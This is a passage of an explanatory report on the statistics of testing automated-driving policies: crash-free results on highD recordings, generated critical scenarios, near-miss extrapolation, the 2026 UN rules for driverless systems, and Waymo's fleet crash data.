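The rule of three assumes that episodes are independent. In highD, 16.5 hours of recordings contain 447 hours of driving, so on average about 27 vehicles are in view at once. A policy tested in place of each vehicle in turn will encounter the same slow truck or traffic jam many times. If it avoids a crash once, it will probably do so again, so the repeated episodes add little information.

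Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of episodes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of episodes from each recording, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes from the same recording. Suppose the 600 episodes come from 60 recordings, ten from each, and ρ is 0.1. They then provide as much information as 316 independent episodes, and the upper bound on the crash rate rises from one crash per 72 km to one per 38 km. Researchers can't estimate ρ from a test in which nothing crashed, so they have to assume a value.

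The small number of sites limits the conclusion even more. A policy might have trouble with a kind of curve or lane layout that none of the six sites has. The rule of three is too rough for n = 6, but solving the original equation gives p = 39 percent. Even if the six sites were a random sample of all highway sites, a policy that handled all six could still fail systematically at up to 39 percent of the others. They are not a random sample, since all six are near Cologne. More episodes from the same sites would not lower the figure.

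A crash-free result is even weaker evidence if researchers tested several policies and published only the best result. A policy whose true crash rate equals the upper bound has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck. If researchers test ten such policies independently, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent.

### Extracting demanding situations from recordings

Most kilometres in highD are uneventful, so researchers can save effort by testing only the demanding parts. Tenbrock and colleagues did this for UN Regulation 157, the first binding international rules for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. As adopted in 2020, the regulation covered automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

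The regulation describes six groups of tests, including one in which another car cuts in. The manufacturer and an independent testing organisation must choose most of the numbers, such as how close that car should be. Tenbrock and colleagues wanted to take these numbers from real traffic.

Their software went through highD from the viewpoint of every vehicle and looked for events such as lane changes and braking. It kept those in which the ego vehicle was going no faster than 70 km/h, because few highD drivers went as slowly as 60 km/h. This produced more than 340 scenarios, including 136 cut-ins and 38 cases in which the vehicle ahead braked at 2 m/s² or more. Eight of the cut-ins began less than 5 m ahead of the ego vehicle.

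The braking cases were much milder, reaching at most 3.3 m/s², while the regulation specifies 6 m/s². From 60 km/h, a car stops in 42 m at 3.3 m/s² and in 23 m at 6 m/s², so the harder braking leaves the car behind far less room. highD contains braking above 6 m/s², but at higher speeds. The simulated cut-ins were also slightly gentler than the originals, because the software replaced each driver's path with a smooth curve.

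To turn failures in such scenarios into a crash rate on real roads, researchers need to know how often each situation occurs:

crashes per km = Σ λᵢ pᵢ

Here λᵢ is the number of times per kilometre that situation i occurs, and pᵢ is the share of those cases in which the policy crashes. We can get λᵢ from recordings. For example, Tenbrock and colleagues found 38 braking cases, and dividing that number by the distance highD's vehicles drove at low speed would give λᵢ for braking. They don't report that distance, so suppose it was 2,000 km.

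If a policy handles all 38 cases without a crash, the upper bound on pᵢ is 3/38. The upper bound on its rate of crashes in braking situations is then

(38 / 2,000) × (3 / 38) = 3 / 2,000 per km

The 38 cancels out, so the bound is the same as for 2,000 km of unselected driving. Extracting the demanding parts saves computing time, but it doesn't add evidence about events too rare to appear in the recording. Researchers can also make the braking harder than anything recorded, but they then need a λᵢ for braking at 6 m/s² in slow traffic, which highD can't provide.

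### Generating critical scenarios

Several research groups now create dangerous situations instead of looking for them. In Zeng and colleagues' method, a language model turns a written description of a situation into a temporal logic specification, which a program checks for errors. A solver then changes another vehicle's recorded or simulated motion just enough to endanger an ego vehicle that doesn't react. The solver also calculates a response for the ego vehicle, to help ensure that a planner could avoid the crash.

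Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 4 percent in the original scenes to 18 percent in the altered CommonRoad scenarios, and Diffusion Planner's rose from 3 to 13 percent.

These rates depend heavily on how dangerous the researchers make the scenarios. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues required the car ahead to brake to a stop, late enough that the ego vehicle would need to brake at more than 4 m/s² once it could respond. On the 82 CommonRoad cases where this worked, Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 14 to 57 percent and Diffusion Planner's from 9 to 28 percent. Flow Planner did worse both times, so the comparison between the planners is still informative, but neither 14 nor 57 percent is its failure rate on real roads.

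Converting them would again require λᵢ. If such a situation came up once per 100,000 km, a planner that failed 57 percent of the time would fail once per 175,000 km. If it came up once per 10 million km, the planner would fail once per 17.5 million km. With the same test result, the planner would be worse than Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in the first case and far better in the second.

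Crash statistics don't give this frequency. Zeng and colleagues produced valid scenarios for 11 types of situation that together precede 46.9 percent of crashes in US statistics, but that percentage leaves out all the situations in which people braked in time. The evidence is also weak for four of the 11 types, because only one attempt produced a valid scenario.

Even with good estimates of how often each situation occurs on real roads, testing mostly dangerous situations can leave the overall crash rate uncertain. Suppose that 1 percent of braking on real roads is hard and the rest is mild. Researchers run 50 tests of each, and the policy crashes in 20 of the hard ones and none of the mild ones. The estimated crash rate on real roads is 40 percent of 1 percent, or 0.4 percent per braking event. But 50 crash-free tests only show that the policy crashes in less than 6 percent of mild cases,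 and mild cases are almost all of real driving. The true rate could therefore be about 6 percent. It would take about 740 crash-free tests of mild braking to bring its contribution to the uncertainty down to 0.4 percent.

Search methods make the frequencies even harder to determine. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, let the planner under test drive several cars at once. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a set of scenarios, scores each for the number and variety of interactions between the cars, then combines and alters the best ones. It also favours scenarios with few cars. In one example, a planner avoids a preprogrammed car, but when a second planner drives that car from the same start to the same goal, the two cars collide.

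Cavaleri and colleagues report that their method triggered more varied interactions than earlier methods, both with the planner FRENETIX in CommonRoad and with Apollo, Baidu's driving software. A collision found this way reveals a weakness that a test with one planner would miss. But how often it would happen on the road depends on how many automated cars are nearby, which changes as fleets grow.

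Researchers can also specify a situation by ranges of values. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) generates CommonRoad simulations from abstract descriptions, such as an overtaking manoeuvre that begins 10 to 20 m behind another car. The description doesn't include how often drivers start at each distance. If a planner fails only at the shorter distances, its failure rate depends on how the software picks values from the range.

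### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so even a small recording may contain enough of them to compare two policies. A common measure is how often the time to collision falls below a threshold such as 1.5 s.

Time to collision can miss dangerous situations. A car that follows 3 m behind another at exactly the same speed has an infinite time to collision because the gap isn't closing, though time headway would show the danger. Data errors can also produce false near misses, such as when highD still assigns a car to the lane it has almost left.

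The simplest way to estimate a policy's crash rate from near misses is to multiply its near-miss rate by the fraction of near misses that lead to a crash. If a policy has one near miss per 100 km, and one near miss in 100,000 leads to a crash, the estimate is one crash per 10 million km. But a fraction measured on human drivers may be wrong for a planner. People often get into near misses because they looked away, and they usually recover once they look back. A planner doesn't get distracted, but it may make the same error every time it meets the same situation.

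Researchers can instead extrapolate from the policy's near misses. Suppose it has to brake harder than 4 m/s² in one encounter in 100, and each additional 2 m/s² makes such encounters ten times rarer. It would then need more than 8 m/s², roughly the limit for an ordinary car, in one encounter in 10,000. A few thousand crash-free encounters would be enough for this estimate, but it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the hardest braking observed. If each step made such encounters only five times rarer, the estimate would be one in 2,500.

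Some failures also give no warning. A planner that ignores stationary vehicles may have no near misses until it drives into one at full speed. highD has hardly any stationary vehicles blocking a lane, so neither the crash count nor the near-miss count would reveal this flaw.

### What regulators accept as evidence

Regulators now ask for an argument based on several kinds of evidence. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Bennett Jones. The manufacturer must show this in a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, and auditors examine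 how the company manages safety. The rules rely more on these documents and on monitoring cars in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Simulation counts as evidence alongside track and public-road tests, but the manufacturer has to show that it is credible. UN News (2026) reports strict credibility criteria for virtual test tools. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also make manufacturers document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. For a crash-free result on highD, that would presumably mean stating that the other cars didn't react and that the recordings include no driving in rain. Regulators have not settled how far simulation may replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations, and GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels and safety margins among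 the open issues from a workshop on that question.

Technical standards help manufacturers choose test scenarios but don't supply the missing frequencies. Zeng and colleagues describe ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving. It combines three kinds of road section, two behaviours of the ego vehicle and four movements of another vehicle into 24 basic highway scenarios. Unlike the US crash statistics, it doesn't give each scenario's share of crashes.

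### Crash data from driverless fleets

The most direct evidence comes from driverless cars already on the road. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company reports 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (three instead of 58), and 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury. It adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and it counts crashes regardless of fault.

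The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, so their rate is uncertain by roughly 15 percent in either direction, which is far less than the difference from human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) objects that the distance Waymo's cars have driven is tiny compared with the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, but this objection is weak because the crash count matters more than the share of total miles.

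*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also favours Waymo, though by a smaller margin. It compared crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report even trivial contacts, while people often report nothing, so the researchers read accounts of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that 22 percent at least possibly met that standard. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 percent less often than people. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40 percent less often.

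ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for any other company.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, the closest American equivalent of the roads in highD. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The comparisons also use a lower standard than the new UN rules. The human drivers they count include people who were drunk or looking at a phone, and Waymo explains that nobody has mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. Its cars could therefore crash far less often than the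 average driver and still be less safe than a competent and careful one.
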